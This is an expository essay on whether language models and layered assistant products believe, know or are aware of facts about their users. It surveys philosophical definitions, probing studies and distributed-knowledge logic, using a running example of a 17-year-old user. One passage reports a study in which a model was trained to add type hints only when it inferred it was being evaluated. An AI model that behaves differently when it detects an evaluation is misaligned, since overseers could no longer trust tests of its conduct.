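Philosophers disagree about what believing is. *Dispositionalists* hold that S believes *p* if S tends to behave as if *p* were true. *Interpretivists* (or *interpretationists*), from whom Chalmers borrowed his test for quasi-belief, attribute to S the combination of beliefs and desires that best explains what S does. Dennett and Donald Davidson are prominent examples. Other philosophers require an *internal representation*, a state inside S that stands for *p* and helps to produce the behaviour. Two assistants might give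 identical replies, one by working out each user's age and the other by looking up answers that a programmer wrote in advance. Someone who requires an internal representation has a reason to treat the two assistants differently, but a dispositionalist does not.

### Five definitions of knowledge for language models

Machine-learning researchers have often used a simpler standard: a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model can answer "Berlin" here and "Hamburg" when someone rewords the sentence. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) therefore restated five philosophical definitions of knowledge for a language model M. They count M as believing *p* if M gives *p* high confidence compared with the alternatives.

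Their strictest definition is *tb-knowledge*, for "true belief", which follows Crispin Sartwell. M tb-knows *p* if *p* is true and M meets three conditions:

1. M believes *p*.
2. M believes every *q* that follows from *p*.
3. M believes no *q* that implies not-*p*.

To test for it, researchers would have to measure M's confidence in *p*, in a large sample of its consequences, and in statements that conflict with it. Fierro and colleagues tried a miniature version of this test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with the proposition that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed that platypuses are mammals and that they have fur. But it also affirmed that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. By this definition, the model did not know that platypuses are mammals.

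That verdict depends on reading "mammals do not lay eggs" as allowing no exceptions. Many people would say the sentence while remembering that platypuses lay eggs, and see no conflict. The second condition is even harder to meet because nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, so if tb-knowledge is the right standard, people know very little.

*J-knowledge* is justified true belief. A model must believe a truth, and someone must be able to find a justification for it, either by tracing the belief to training data that clearly states it or by checking a chain of reasoning that leads to it. When Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3 to explain step by step, it listed what makes an animal a mammal, noted that platypuses produce milk, and described them as unusual mammals that lay eggs. The steps were correct, so they concluded that it j-knew that platypuses are mammals. This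 assumes that the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer, but a model can also produce a good explanation after the fact. They credit the justified true belief account to Nozick, though he is better known for the tracking account.

Under the *g-knowledge* definition, M knows *p* if *p* is in its "knowledge bank". The definition draws on Timothy Williamson's view that knowledge is basic and cannot be analysed into belief plus other conditions. If the bank contains whatever a model outputs, every error counts as knowledge, and Fierro and colleagues advise against using the definition in that form. A more interesting version would require a separate component that holds what the model knows. They had not heard of anyone finding such a component inside a language model, though some researchers had added one. A layered product's memory store is an obvious candidate, but it can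 contain false notes, and Williamson holds that only truths can be known.

*V-knowledge*, for "virtue", follows Linda Zagzebski. A model M v-knows a proposition *p* if *p* is true, M believes it, and only truthfulness motivates the belief. Zagzebski describes a judge who convicts a man by an impeccable procedure, unaware that the evidence is fabricated. Someone secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge sentences the right man, but not because of any virtue in the judge's work. For a fact about a user, a test would have to show that the model took the fact from a reliable part of its context and did not guess. There is no agreed way to establish the motive. The word "only" also makes the criterion hard for chat models to meet, because their developers train them to be agreeable as well as accurate.

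The last definition, *p-knowledge*, comes from J. L. Austin, and the letter stands for "predictive". M p-knows *p* if it probably tb-knows *p* and the consequences of *p* that matter for the purpose at hand. If engineers edit a model to place the footballer Lionel Messi in a new team, the edit succeeds by this standard only if the model also changes the league he plays in and the country where he lives. Llama-3 passed the platypus test under this definition, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is true of nearly all mammals. For an assistant told that its user is 17, a fair test would include leases, age limits and school, but could leave out irrelevant consequences, such as the user's age being a prime number.

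### What 105 philosophers and computer scientists thought

Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 volunteers, recruited through mailing lists and personal contacts. Of these, 50.4% described themselves as philosophers and 36.2% as computer scientists. Respondents rated everyday wordings of the five definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, "agree" means a rating of 4 or 5 and "disagree" a rating of 1 or 2.

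| Statement or question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is true belief | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| It is justified true belief | 47% agree, 33.9% disagree | 57% agree |
| It is of its own kind (g-knowledge) | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| It comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| It is belief that helps prediction | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |
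| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Could they in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

Philosophers and computer scientists agree most about virtue and justification. They disagree about whether true belief is enough for knowledge, and even more about whether the models of 2024 knew anything. Only 22% of the philosophers and 7% of the computer scientists denied that non-human entities, including animals and machines, can know things, so the philosophers were not simply reserving knowledge for people. When asked whether knowledge needs a different definition for non-humans, 33% of philosophers and 44% of computer scientists said yes, while 30% and 34% wanted the same definition for both.

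The survey's wording may explain part of the split. To keep the survey short, the researchers left out the requirement that a believer also accept what follows from a belief, so nobody rated tb-knowledge as the researchers had formalised it. They also suspect that the word "useful" in the statement about prediction put some people off. The sample was also small. Even a random sample of 38 computer scientists would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and these were volunteers. The difference between 62% and 57% on virtue is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between 11% and 34% on current models is harder to attribute to chance.

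A survey of experts can show how philosophers and computer scientists use the word "know", and so which evidence is likely to persuade them. If a laboratory says its model "knows" a user's age because it answers correctly, many computer scientists may accept the description and most philosophers will ask for more evidence. The survey cannot settle whether the model knows. The definition that philosophers liked best has no established test, and the one closest to how engineers evaluate models was unpopular with philosophers. Fierro and colleagues' figures do not support their conclusion that most scholars think language models have the potential to know in some sense, because only a little over a third of the two groups combined answered yes.

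### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

All but one of Fierro and colleagues' definitions of knowledge include belief, which they measure by a model's confidence in an answer. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what would have to be true inside a model for it to have something like a belief. Economists can study a person's beliefs by offering a choice between a dollar if *P* is true and a dollar if *Q* is true. A language model cannot collect the dollar and may have no preference for money. But researchers can read and edit every number in the model's computation, which nobody can do with a brain. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal marker of truth and set four conditions for it, each of which a marker can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

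*Accuracy* requires the marker to be right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. To test this, researchers train a probe, a simple predictor whose only input is the model's activations, to separate true statements from false ones. They then try it on new statements. Herrmann and Levinstein earlier examined probes that scored above 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected a property that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences. Other properties could mislead a probe in the same way, such as whether a statement is easy to verify online or believed by most Westerners.

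*Coherence* means that the marker should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and reverse when a sentence is negated. A method that reads the model's belief in A and in B should also be able to read its belief in "A and B". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer's probabilities for "even" and "odd" add up to one. Coherence is not sufficient either, because a marker that tracks "most Westerners believe this" can also be coherent.

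A marker has *uniformity* if the same method of reading it works across subjects. Researchers can test for this by training a probe on statements about cities and applying it to statements about numbers or job candidates. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separates true from false can differ even between plain and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity. They admit that the condition serves the researcher. A model that tracked truth differently for every subject would have beliefs of a sort, but nobody could read them systematically.

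*Use* requires the marker to affect what the model does. Researchers can test this by changing the marker and checking whether the output changes as it should. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model which of two record players, priced at $50 and $75, to buy to save money. If someone edits the model's activations so that "75 is bigger than 50" registers as false, and the model then recommends the more expensive one "because it is cheaper", that is evidence that it was using the belief. The test is harder than it looks because what a system does with a belief depends on its aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would behave quite differently.

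The four conditions apply at a single moment. People's beliefs also tend to last from one day to the next, but Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must do so, partly because a standard model keeps no memory between conversations. They expect the question to matter more for systems with lasting memory, which now include ordinary consumer assistants.

### Whether it is a mistake to ask

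Goldstein and Levinstein defend the idea that language models represent the world, and treat it as unsettled whether they have beliefs and desires in the everyday sense. They collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation:

- Internal states must carry information about the world.
- They must help cause behaviour.
- They must support recognisable reasoning.
- Their structure must mirror the structure of what they represent.
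- They must result from some process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five to some degree, with training as the process of selection.

Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes of its activations identified whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's next moves changed to match. The model also played well from an opening that they had left out of training, so it had not merely memorised games. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge less favourable evidence, including a finding that Othello-GPT relies partly on a patchwork of special-purpose rules.

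Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about action. Interpretationists need behaviour that is stable enough to explain by beliefs and goals, and a small change in wording can make a language model behave very differently. They consider this instability perhaps the most serious threat to their case, and suggest two replies. Each session might be a separate agent with its own beliefs. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain the varied answers, in which case the model sometimes says what it does not believe. It is more natural to attribute beliefs to coding agents, which plan long tasks and recover from errors. But the user sets an agent's goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein describe current agents as starting each session from a blank slate. For many consumer assistants, that description fits the chat model but not the product, which has a memory store.

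In *The Epistemological AI Turn*, Krzanowski and Lipińska (2026) argue that attributing knowledge to a language model, in the sense of justified true belief, is a *category mistake*, like asking what colour a number is. On their account, belief is a mental attitude of assent, and only humans and some animals have mental states. Justification means having reasons, whereas a model's written explanation shows at best how it formed an answer. They also argue that a model's output follows statistical patterns and is not aimed at the facts. Unlike Bennett and Hacker's objection about brains, theirs would still apply if people attributed the knowledge to the product instead of the chat model.

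Krzanowski and Lipińska object to both of the previous proposals. They argue that the five definitions rest on digital inputs or on what a system does, with no grounding in the real world or in human cognition. In their view, the four conditions for belief concern how a model functions internally and do not supply the kind of justification the classical analysis needs. They propose a separate word, "knowledgeS", for the structured output of language models and the learned patterns behind it. They concede that one could redefine belief and justification to suit machines, but doubt that this would solve any problem.

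Defenders of machine belief can respond that the argument assumes its conclusion. If belief is by definition something only humans and animals have, no experiment on a model could help answer the question. Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that text cuts a model off from the world, since cats cause people to write about cats and that writing shapes the model. A barometer also represents a coming storm, even though the storm did not cause its reading. Many current models take in images as well. Redefining belief could also help predict what an assistant will do. A chat model that has merely matched the word "homework" may miss a teenager who never mentions school, while one that represents its user as a minor should also respond differently to questions about alcohol and leases.

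Krzanowski and Lipińska's own paper weakens the charge that attributing knowledge to AI systems is a category mistake. They allow that a future system might meet the standard of justified true belief, but no engineering could achieve that if the attribution were a category mistake. They also count truth among the things that language models lack. In the classical analysis, however, truth belongs to the proposition, and the user in the example is 17 no matter what holds the record. They seem to mean that models do not seek the truth, which is a claim about belief or justification. Their conclusion is also narrower than the term "category mistake" suggests, since they set aside alternatives to justified true belief and grant that reliabilism could allow for knowledge in machines.

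Their remarks about lived experience are more persuasive, but they concern a different kind of knowledge. The philosopher L. A. Paul distinguishes knowing facts about an experience from knowing what the experience is like, and holds that a person may be able to learn the latter only by having it. An assistant could have every fact in a teenager's file and not know what it is like to be 17 and looking for somewhere to live, but that would not show that it failed to know the user's age. Someone may also have knowledge they never put into words. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, in a sense she takes from Martin Davies.

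### Applying the criteria to the 17-year-old

If the company's cut-off is 0.6, the classifier's score is enough to restrict the account. The proposition that the user is under 18 is true, so every disagreement about whether this is known concerns belief and what connects the belief to the truth.

The *memory store* has no beliefs on any of these accounts except the loosest reading of g-knowledge. Even on that reading, its entry is about the user's school year and does not settle whether the user is 18. The store meets some of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions if they are stretched to cover a database. The same method can read notes on every subject, and deleting a note can change a reply. But the store can hold two contradictory notes, and nothing connects a note to what follows from it.

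The *age classifier* comes closer. Its score concerns the right proposition, and lowering the score from 0.7 to 0.5 would lift the restrictions, so it meets the use criterion. If it is well calibrated, it also meets a form of the accuracy criterion. It fails the part of coherence that covers combinations of propositions, because it has no score for "under 18 and in the final school year". A reliabilist would hesitate to call the result knowledge, because three in ten accounts with a score of 0.7 belong to adults. And if the score reflects the sibling's jokes, the classifier is at best right by luck, as John is about the sheep.

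Given only the school note, the *chat model* does not believe that the user is a minor, unless it has drawn that conclusion from something else in the conversation. Its reply might reveal such a conclusion even if it denied having one. It has a much better claim to know that the user is in the final year of school, because it can reason from that fact, apply it to the lease, and justify it with the note. A strict philosopher would ask how old the note is. It would take experiments to establish whether the model's activations contain a marker that meets all four conditions, since the text of the reply cannot settle this.

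The *whole product* is the hardest case. It behaves as if the user were a minor when it restricts the account, and as if the user might be an adult when it answers the question about the lease. A dispositionalist would have to call this a partial belief. An interpretationist might explain both actions without attributing any belief. Just as people buy fire insurance without believing their house will burn down, a company may restrict an account at 70% without believing the user is a minor, because exposing a child to adult content is worse than inconveniencing an adult.

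| Criterion | Memory store | Age classifier | Chat model | Whole product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds information that settles the matter | No | No | No | Yes, across two records |
| Acts as if the user is a minor | No | No, it supplies a score | No | In part |
| Has a reliable verdict | No verdict | Doubtful at 0.7 | No verdict | Doubtful, as it relies on the score |
| Is coherent across combined statements | No | No | Open to testing | No |
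| Has mental states (Krzanowski and Lipińska) | No | No | No | No |

The choice of knower matters most for storage and behaviour. The product holds information that no single component holds, and it restricts the account, a step the chat model neither takes nor is informed of. Treating the whole product as the knower therefore adds evidence and abilities, but it makes it harder to find one consistent view of the user. A single component may contain few judgements about the user and no conflicts among them, while the product combines components that were never designed to agree. The choice matters less for reliability, since a weak score is equally weak whether it is attributed to the classifier or to the product, and it does not affect the category-mistake objection.

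Under tb-knowledge, as Fierro and colleagues define it, a believer must accept whatever follows from each proposition it believes, taken singly. Neither record alone establishes that the user is 17, so the product could satisfy the definition for each record without ever drawing that conclusion. It would fail only if the two records together counted as one of its beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition covers this case, because it requires an attitude to "A and B" wherever there are attitudes to A and to B.

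Helton's requirement that beliefs be able to respond to evidence separates the components in yet another way. Suppose some months later the user types, "I turned 18 today." The chat model can use this information in its next sentence. The school note stays as it was, the classifier may take weeks to change its score, and the account remains restricted until a program or employee lifts the restriction. Under this requirement, the product has a belief about the user's age only if its engineers have built a way for the user's statement to reach the account.

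## Criteria for having the concept of a user and for being aware of one

Suppose the engineers build such a route, so that the age in the account record changes to 18 as soon as the user types "I turned 18 today." The record would be up to date, but nothing in the database would represent the idea that somebody had typed the sentence. Similarly, nothing in a thermostat represents a person. Someone who walks into a cold room warms the air slightly and may make the heating switch off sooner, but a kettle would have the same effect.

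An advertising table contains far more information than a thermostat. One row might give a shopper's age band, postcode, income and likelihood of buying running shoes, under a customer number. But the software that sorts the rows would work the same way if they described crates in a warehouse, because nothing it does depends on a row being about someone who can ask a question, misunderstand the answer or lie about their age.

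For an assistant, the concept of a user is roughly the concept of a person who is asking and will read the reply. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have any concept, and every criterion they have proposed has problems.

### Sorting cases and drawing inferences

In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor argues against what he considers the standard view of twentieth-century philosophy, that people have the concept of a dog if they can tell dogs from other things and will draw some of the inferences that hold for dogs. By that standard, a system with the concept of a user should be able to tell the person asking from the people mentioned in the message, and a person from an automated script. It should also infer that a user who asks a question probably doesn't know the answer, and that the user has seen the replies but not the hidden instructions.

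Sorting is a flawed test for having a concept because a system can sort correctly by the wrong feature. Fodor points out that if dogs bark and nothing else does, someone who has only the concept of a barker can still separate the dogs from everything else. Similarly, an assistant's harness puts a marker in front of each of the user's messages, so any program could pick out the user's text by searching for the marker.

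Researchers can test for this by having an automated script send messages in the user's place, much as one might present a dog that doesn't bark. But some features always occur together. A figure is a triangle exactly when it is closed and has three straight sides, so no drawing could reveal which of the two concepts someone is using. Requiring that the person sort *by the concept of a triangle* would assume what the test was meant to establish.

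No one can sort every case either. Fodor grants that the most one could ask is that someone sort good examples correctly in favourable conditions, but he argues that this ability doesn't carry over to combined concepts. Good examples of pet fish are not good examples of pets or of fish. Similarly, a model might recognise typical users and typical minors but miss a typical underage user, because that user may well claim to be 25.

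It can also be unclear what would count as a mistake. Millière and Buckner discuss a frog whose neurons respond to flies and occasionally to bees. If the response stands for whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Similarly, a pattern of activations that responds to any text in the user's position may represent only that position, in which case it isn't wrong when a script sends the text. Philosophers usually settle such cases by asking what evolution or training selected the response to do. For a chat model the answer may be unclear, since training could have rewarded responding to the position as well as responding to a user.

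An inferential criterion must specify which inferences matter. If all of them do, two people who disagree about anything to do with dogs have different concepts of a dog, and hardly anyone shares a concept with anyone else. If only some matter, there must be a principled way to choose them, and Fodor thinks nobody has found one. For example, it is not obvious that "the user has an age" should count, because companies connect their own software to chat models, so the user may be a program rather than a person.

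Fodor proposes that having the concept of a dog is being able to think about dogs *as such*. Thinking about Granny's favourite animals would not be enough, even if those happened to be dogs. This proposal does not supply a test. But his objections are to theories of what having a concept consists in, so sorting and inferring can still be good evidence of having one.

### Recombining "user" with other concepts

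Gareth Evans proposed a further criterion in 1982, the *Generality Constraint*. In slightly simplified form:

- A thinker who can think that *a* is F can also think that *a* is G, for every property G of which the thinker has a concept.
- The same thinker can think that *b* is F, for every *b* the thinker can think about.

Suppose an assistant can represent that this user is 17 and that the landlord has misread the lease. By Evans's constraint, these count as thoughts only if the assistant can also represent that this user has misread the lease and that the landlord is 17. If it has the concept of asking on someone's behalf, it should also be able to represent that this user is doing so, even if no component has ever stored that information.

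Oddly, the advertising table seems to meet the generality constraint. Any row can take any value in any column, so a table that can list one customer as 17 can list every other customer as 17. Clapp and Duhau, in *Varieties of the generality constraint*, show how such results arise. Evans's wording leaves open what it is to be *able* to have a thought, what it is to *have* one, and how many of the recombined thoughts a thinker must manage. The constraint is trivial if all three are read loosely, and people fail it if all three are read strictly. For instance, English speakers can tell that "The health care bill passed Obama" is grammatical but have no idea what would make it true. Evans allowed that the constraint may be an ideal that human thought only approaches. *The Generality of Particular Thought* argues against a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one.

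A workable standard for assistants lies somewhere between these readings. The system should be able to form the new combination, and the combination should have the right consequences. For example, an assistant that learns that the user, not the landlord, has misread the lease should stop drafting a complaint and explain the clause to the user. The advertising table fails this standard because entering a value in a cell has only the consequences a programmer has written for that column.

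Peter Carruthers's example of a bee, which Clapp and Duhau discuss, is more directly relevant to layered products. A bee navigates by the sun outside the hive, and by gravity and smell in the dark inside it. It might be able to represent nectar as 200 metres north of the hive, and the brood chamber as above it, but not nectar as 200 metres north of the brood chamber. Carruthers concluded that, under a strong Generality Constraint, most animals would probably not count as having thoughts. Clapp and Duhau reply that the bee may have two systems of representation, each with its own grammar. The mixed thought would be ungrammatical in both, so the bee's inability to think it would not violate the constraint.

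The product in the lease example resembles the bee, because no component can combine the classifier's number with the memory store's sentences to form "the person with a score of 0.7 is in the final year of school". On Clapp and Duhau's reply, this failure would not count against the product, but the reply creates a difficulty for anyone who thinks the whole product has the concept of a user. If the components have separate systems of representation, there is no single system in which the product could have that concept. If they share one, the failure does count against the product.

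The evidence of recombination is better within language models. Millière and Buckner report that in tests on artificial data, standard transformers, the kind of network behind most chat models, combine familiar words in familiar sentence patterns almost perfectly. Transformers at first did very badly with new sentence structures, though later work traced some of these failures to quirks in the tests. Researchers have also found that language models can mark a thing and its attributes with a shared "binding ID". A model that reads "I'm 17 and my sister is 19" needs some such mechanism to track which age belongs to whom. The finding doesn't show whether the model represents the "I" as the person it is answering or just as one of two people in a sentence.

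### Users in general and this user

"Users often skim long answers" is a thought about users in general. To think that *this* user skims long answers, a system must be able to single out one person. Evans held that thinking about an individual requires an "adequate Idea" of it, which is intellectually demanding to acquire, but he also thought it easy to pick up a proper name and use it to refer to someone. *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names* (Sainsbury, 2025) examines the apparent tension between these two claims. Other philosophers reject Evans's requirement because people seem able to think about someone they have heard named even if they know nothing that distinguishes that person from others.

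An assistant has two easy ways to single out its user, and they can pick out different people. The chat model can take the user to be whoever wrote the current message, whereas the memory store goes by the account. When the 19-year-old borrows the account, the 19-year-old writes the messages, but the note about the final school year is about the younger sibling. If the harness copies that note into the context, the chat model may apply a true statement about the younger sibling to the 19-year-old.

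Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, designed an experiment that could help detect such mix-ups. They wrote 40 sessions in which two simulated people share a virtual room with a language model. Each pair has some opposing traits, such as attitudes to crowds or spicy food, which makes it easy to see when the model attributes one person's trait to the other.

The model also had to decide whether each remark was meant for it. Some remarks were worded so ambiguously that guessing would be right half the time. On those, Qwen 3.6, a fairly small open model, was right 56% of the time without information about where the speaker was looking, and 99.5% of the time when told that the speaker was facing the intended listener. When the speaker was facing away from the intended listener, telling the model so cut its accuracy from 55% to 9.2%.

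Head direction played the role that the bark plays in Fodor's account. It was a sensible cue, since the wording gave the model little else to go on and a human listener would probably have followed the speaker's gaze too. Another model, Nemotron 3, failed more clearly by replying to 61.9% of the remarks plainly addressed to the other person.

### The author of a text and the person who gets the answer

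Suppose a grandmother pastes in her 12-year-old grandson's essay and asks whether the argument holds up. The user is the grandmother, not the essay's author, so a model could be very good at working out who wrote a text and still be unable to tell whom it is answering.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers, roughly and incompletely, what the writer of the text believes and wants. It may do the same for other people the text mentions. These inferences affect how the model continues the text.

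Andreas illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both, even where the sets contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles. For each one, a program picked a type at random and drew ten propositions from that type's set. He then trained a small network to predict the articles, without labels showing which type of author wrote each one.

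A probe of the network's activations at the fifth token of new articles identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. This may be close to the maximum. If each token is one proposition, and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, one in 16 type O articles, or about 2% of all articles, will open with five propositions from the same set and up to that point look exactly like the work of a type A or type B author. When Andreas started the network from the average activations for type A articles, it wrote as a type A author 89% of the time.

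He attributes beliefs to the author the network is modelling at the time, such as a type A author, and not to the network itself, because the network contradicts itself from one article to the next. The experiment also shows how a network can represent authors without representing users. The imaginary encyclopedia has writers but no one who asks it anything, and predicting the next proposition never requires representing a reader.

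Large models can sometimes name the author of a text. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that models do this far more often for writers they rate as familiar. However, the person who pasted the text may not be its author.

Chat models also learn from dialogues. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) distinguish between the language model, the deployed system, and "the Assistant", the character whose replies the model writes. In their view, the model first learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. To write the Assistant's next reply well, the model has to take account of the user, so it might represent the user both as the author of the user's messages and as the person the Assistant is answering.

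A sceptic could object that this second speaker is only another character. Marks and colleagues show a model continuing a story about Linda, who asks her former colleague David for a reference without knowing that he wants the same job. The model keeps track of what Linda knows, though she is fictional, and it might keep track of the user in the same way, as a character. One could test this by giving a model the same plea for help twice, once as a message from a user and once as a line in a play that the user is writing. A model with the concept of a user should offer the user help in the first case and address its reply to the user as the playwright in the second.

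### Senses of "aware"

A system might have the concept of a user without being aware that its current user is a minor. Whether it is aware depends partly on what "aware" means. Ned Block called a state *access conscious* if its content is "poised" for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. He did not treat speech as essential, because he wanted to allow that animals such as chimpanzees could have access-conscious states. Stoljar explains in *In Praise of Poise* that "poised" describes a disposition. In this sense, people can be aware that their train leaves at six even when they aren't thinking about it, provided the fact would guide them when it mattered.

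Block contrasted access consciousness with *phenomenal consciousness*, the felt quality of experiences such as pain. Phenomenal consciousness can be set aside here, because a system could use a person's age in its reasoning and replies whether or not it felt anything. Millière and Buckner describe an emerging consensus that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. The reasons they give, such as the models' lack of feedback loops or a living body, are irrelevant to whether a model represents its user.

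Engineers often call a model aware if it can detect a fact about its own situation and behave accordingly. Marks and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to its Python code only during evaluations. The trained model added them when it learned or could infer that someone was evaluating it. Similarly, a model has *user awareness* if it can infer who it is talking to and act on the inference. If it also mentions the inference in its written reasoning or its reply, it shows *verbalised awareness*.

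The engineering sense of awareness is less demanding than Block's. A model could add type hints whenever it detected an evaluation but be unable to use that information for anything else, including answering a direct question about it. Logicians use another sense, in which agents are aware of a proposition if they can consider it at all.

### A score that never reaches the chat model

The chat model in the lease example never receives the classifier's score, so it is not aware of the score in Block's sense. The classifier is not aware of it either, because it produces the score but does not reason from it.

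For the product as a whole the answer is less obvious, because the score controls something the product does. A useful comparison is blindsight, in which damage to the visual part of the brain leaves people reporting that they see nothing in part of their visual field. If shown a line there and asked to guess whether it is vertical or horizontal, they often guess correctly. Yet a thirsty patient will not reach for a glass of water in the same spot. Block denied that such patients have access to what they guess, because the information affects one response and is not available as a premise for others. The product's use of the score is just as narrow. It restricts the account, but it cannot use the score when the user asks about the lease, or explain the restriction in the chat.

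A fixed cut-off is a poor case of rational control, even if the harness controls the product and the score reaches the part of the harness that sets restrictions. The rule still applies when the user gives a convincing reason to think the score is wrong. A component that weighed the score against the school note and the user's own statements would be a better candidate.

Because "poised" describes a disposition, small changes in the software can alter the verdict. Suppose the engineers give the chat model a tool for looking up the account's age score, and the model reliably uses it when age is relevant. The score would then be available for reasoning and speech even in a conversation about pasta, where the model has no reason to look it up. Without such a tool, the score is unavailable to the model, even if the engineers could add one. Adding it would make a different product and would not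 show that the original had access to the score, just as surgery that restored a patient's sight would not show that the patient could see before the operation.

### Tests for a component and for the whole product

Each criterion suggests an experiment on the chat model and another on the product, using a test account.

| Criterion | Test on the chat model | Test on the whole product | Result that counts against attribution |
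|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Put a server's automatic error reports where the user's messages go | Let a script run the account for a week | Replies or saved notes describe the script's feelings or hobbies |
| Inferring | Mention a letter the user hasn't opened, then ask what the user knows | Store the same fact in memory and ask in a new chat | The answer assumes the user has read the letter |
| Recombining | Swap facts between the user and the landlord | Put one fact in memory and another in the account, and ask a question that needs both | The system handles each fact alone but not the new combination |
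| This user | Have two named speakers with opposite tastes take turns | Have two siblings share an account and say who is typing | One person's traits turn up in advice to the other |
| Author and user | Paste in a child's essay and ask for marking advice | Have a teacher upload a whole class's essays | The system treats the teacher as a child |
| Access | Supply the user's age, then test reasoning, action and speech separately | Change the classifier's score and watch the same three | The change affects only one fixed response |

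A single failure would be weak evidence against attribution because, as Millière and Buckner stress, performance on a task can differ from the underlying competence. A chat model might appear to lack information about a user's age because its hidden instructions forbid discussing it. It might also pass the essay test because its training data contained many teachers asking for marking advice. Researchers can vary the wording and invent less familiar cases, such as a locksmith who pastes in a burglar's diary. A pattern of failures across these variations would be stronger evidence.

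The chat model and the product can also get different results on the same row. When the teacher uploads the essays, the chat model may correctly address its advice to an adult with 30 pupils. But an age classifier that relies partly on topics of conversation could raise the account's score for "under 18", and the product would then restrict the teacher. A better chat model would not fix this. The engineers would have to give the classifier a way to distinguish what a user writes from what they paste in, or pass the chat model's judgement about the teacher to the component that sets the restrictions.

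## Formal definitions of knowledge for systems with many parts

Passing a judgement from one component to another is routine in *distributed computing*, the study of programs that run on separate machines and exchange messages. For instance, a machine that sends a packet of data keeps a copy until the receiver acknowledges it, because until then the sender does not know that the packet has arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) gave this use of "know" an exact definition. Halpern and Moses expected different definitions to suit different purposes. With theirs, an analyst can calculate what each component of an assistant knows about the user, and what the components know only when their information is combined.

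### Knowledge by local state

A component's *local state* is all the information it has at a given moment. For the chat model this is the context, and for the memory store it is the stored notes. A *run* is one complete history of the system, which specifies every component's local state at every moment, along with relevant facts about the outside world, such as the user's age. The analyst represents a product by the set of all its possible runs.

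A component *i* knows a fact *p*, written Kᵢ*p*, if and only if *p* is true at every moment in every possible run when *i* has the same local state as it has now. The present moment is one of these, so a component can know only what is true.

Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, apply the definition to poker players and robots, and find it useful even for the wires in a computer. Under this definition, a component can know a fact without storing a sentence that states it. Suppose a product opens its voice mode only to users who have passed an age check, and the check never fails. The voice software then knows that its user is an adult because it runs only for adults, even though it has no record of anyone's age. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, contrast this approach with the classical one in AI, which places knowledge in the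 data structures that store facts, so the voice software would know nothing about its user's age.

Whether a component knows a fact can depend on what the analyst counts as its local state. Halpern and Moses consider both a component's current state and its complete history. If a chat model's local state is its current context, the model forgets the user's age when the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the message that gave it. If the local state is everything the model has processed in that conversation, the model still knows the age but cannot use it. The current context is the better choice for a model that keeps nothing between replies.

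### Individual, distributed and common knowledge

A group can know a fact in several senses. The table leaves out the name of the group, which is the same throughout.

| Symbol | In words | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Kᵢ*p* | Component *i* knows *p* | *p* holds in every situation compatible with *i*'s local state |
| D*p* | The group has distributed knowledge of *p* | *p* holds in every situation compatible with all the members' local states at once |
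| S*p* | Someone knows *p* | Kᵢ*p* for at least one member |
| E*p* | Everyone knows *p* | Kᵢ*p* for every member |
| C*p* | *p* is common knowledge | E*p*, EE*p*, EEE*p* and so on without end |

Common knowledge of a fact implies that everyone in the group knows it, which implies that someone knows it, which implies that the group has distributed knowledge of it. Distributed knowledge is what an observer would know if they could see every member's local state. In an example from Fagin and colleagues, Alice knows that Bob loves either Carol or Susan, and Charlie knows that Bob doesn't love Carol. Together they have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan. These kinds of group knowledge differ because products keep information in separate places. They would be the same if all of a system's components relied only on one shared memory.

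In the lease example, the memory store and the chat model both know that the user is 17 or 18, so everyone in this pair knows it. But the store contains the same notes whether or not the harness copies one into a context, so the store does not know that the chat model knows. EE*p* therefore fails, and the fact is not common knowledge. The harness could send the store an acknowledgement, but then the chat model would not know whether it had arrived. Halpern and Moses prove that messages cannot produce common knowledge in a system that does not guarantee their delivery.

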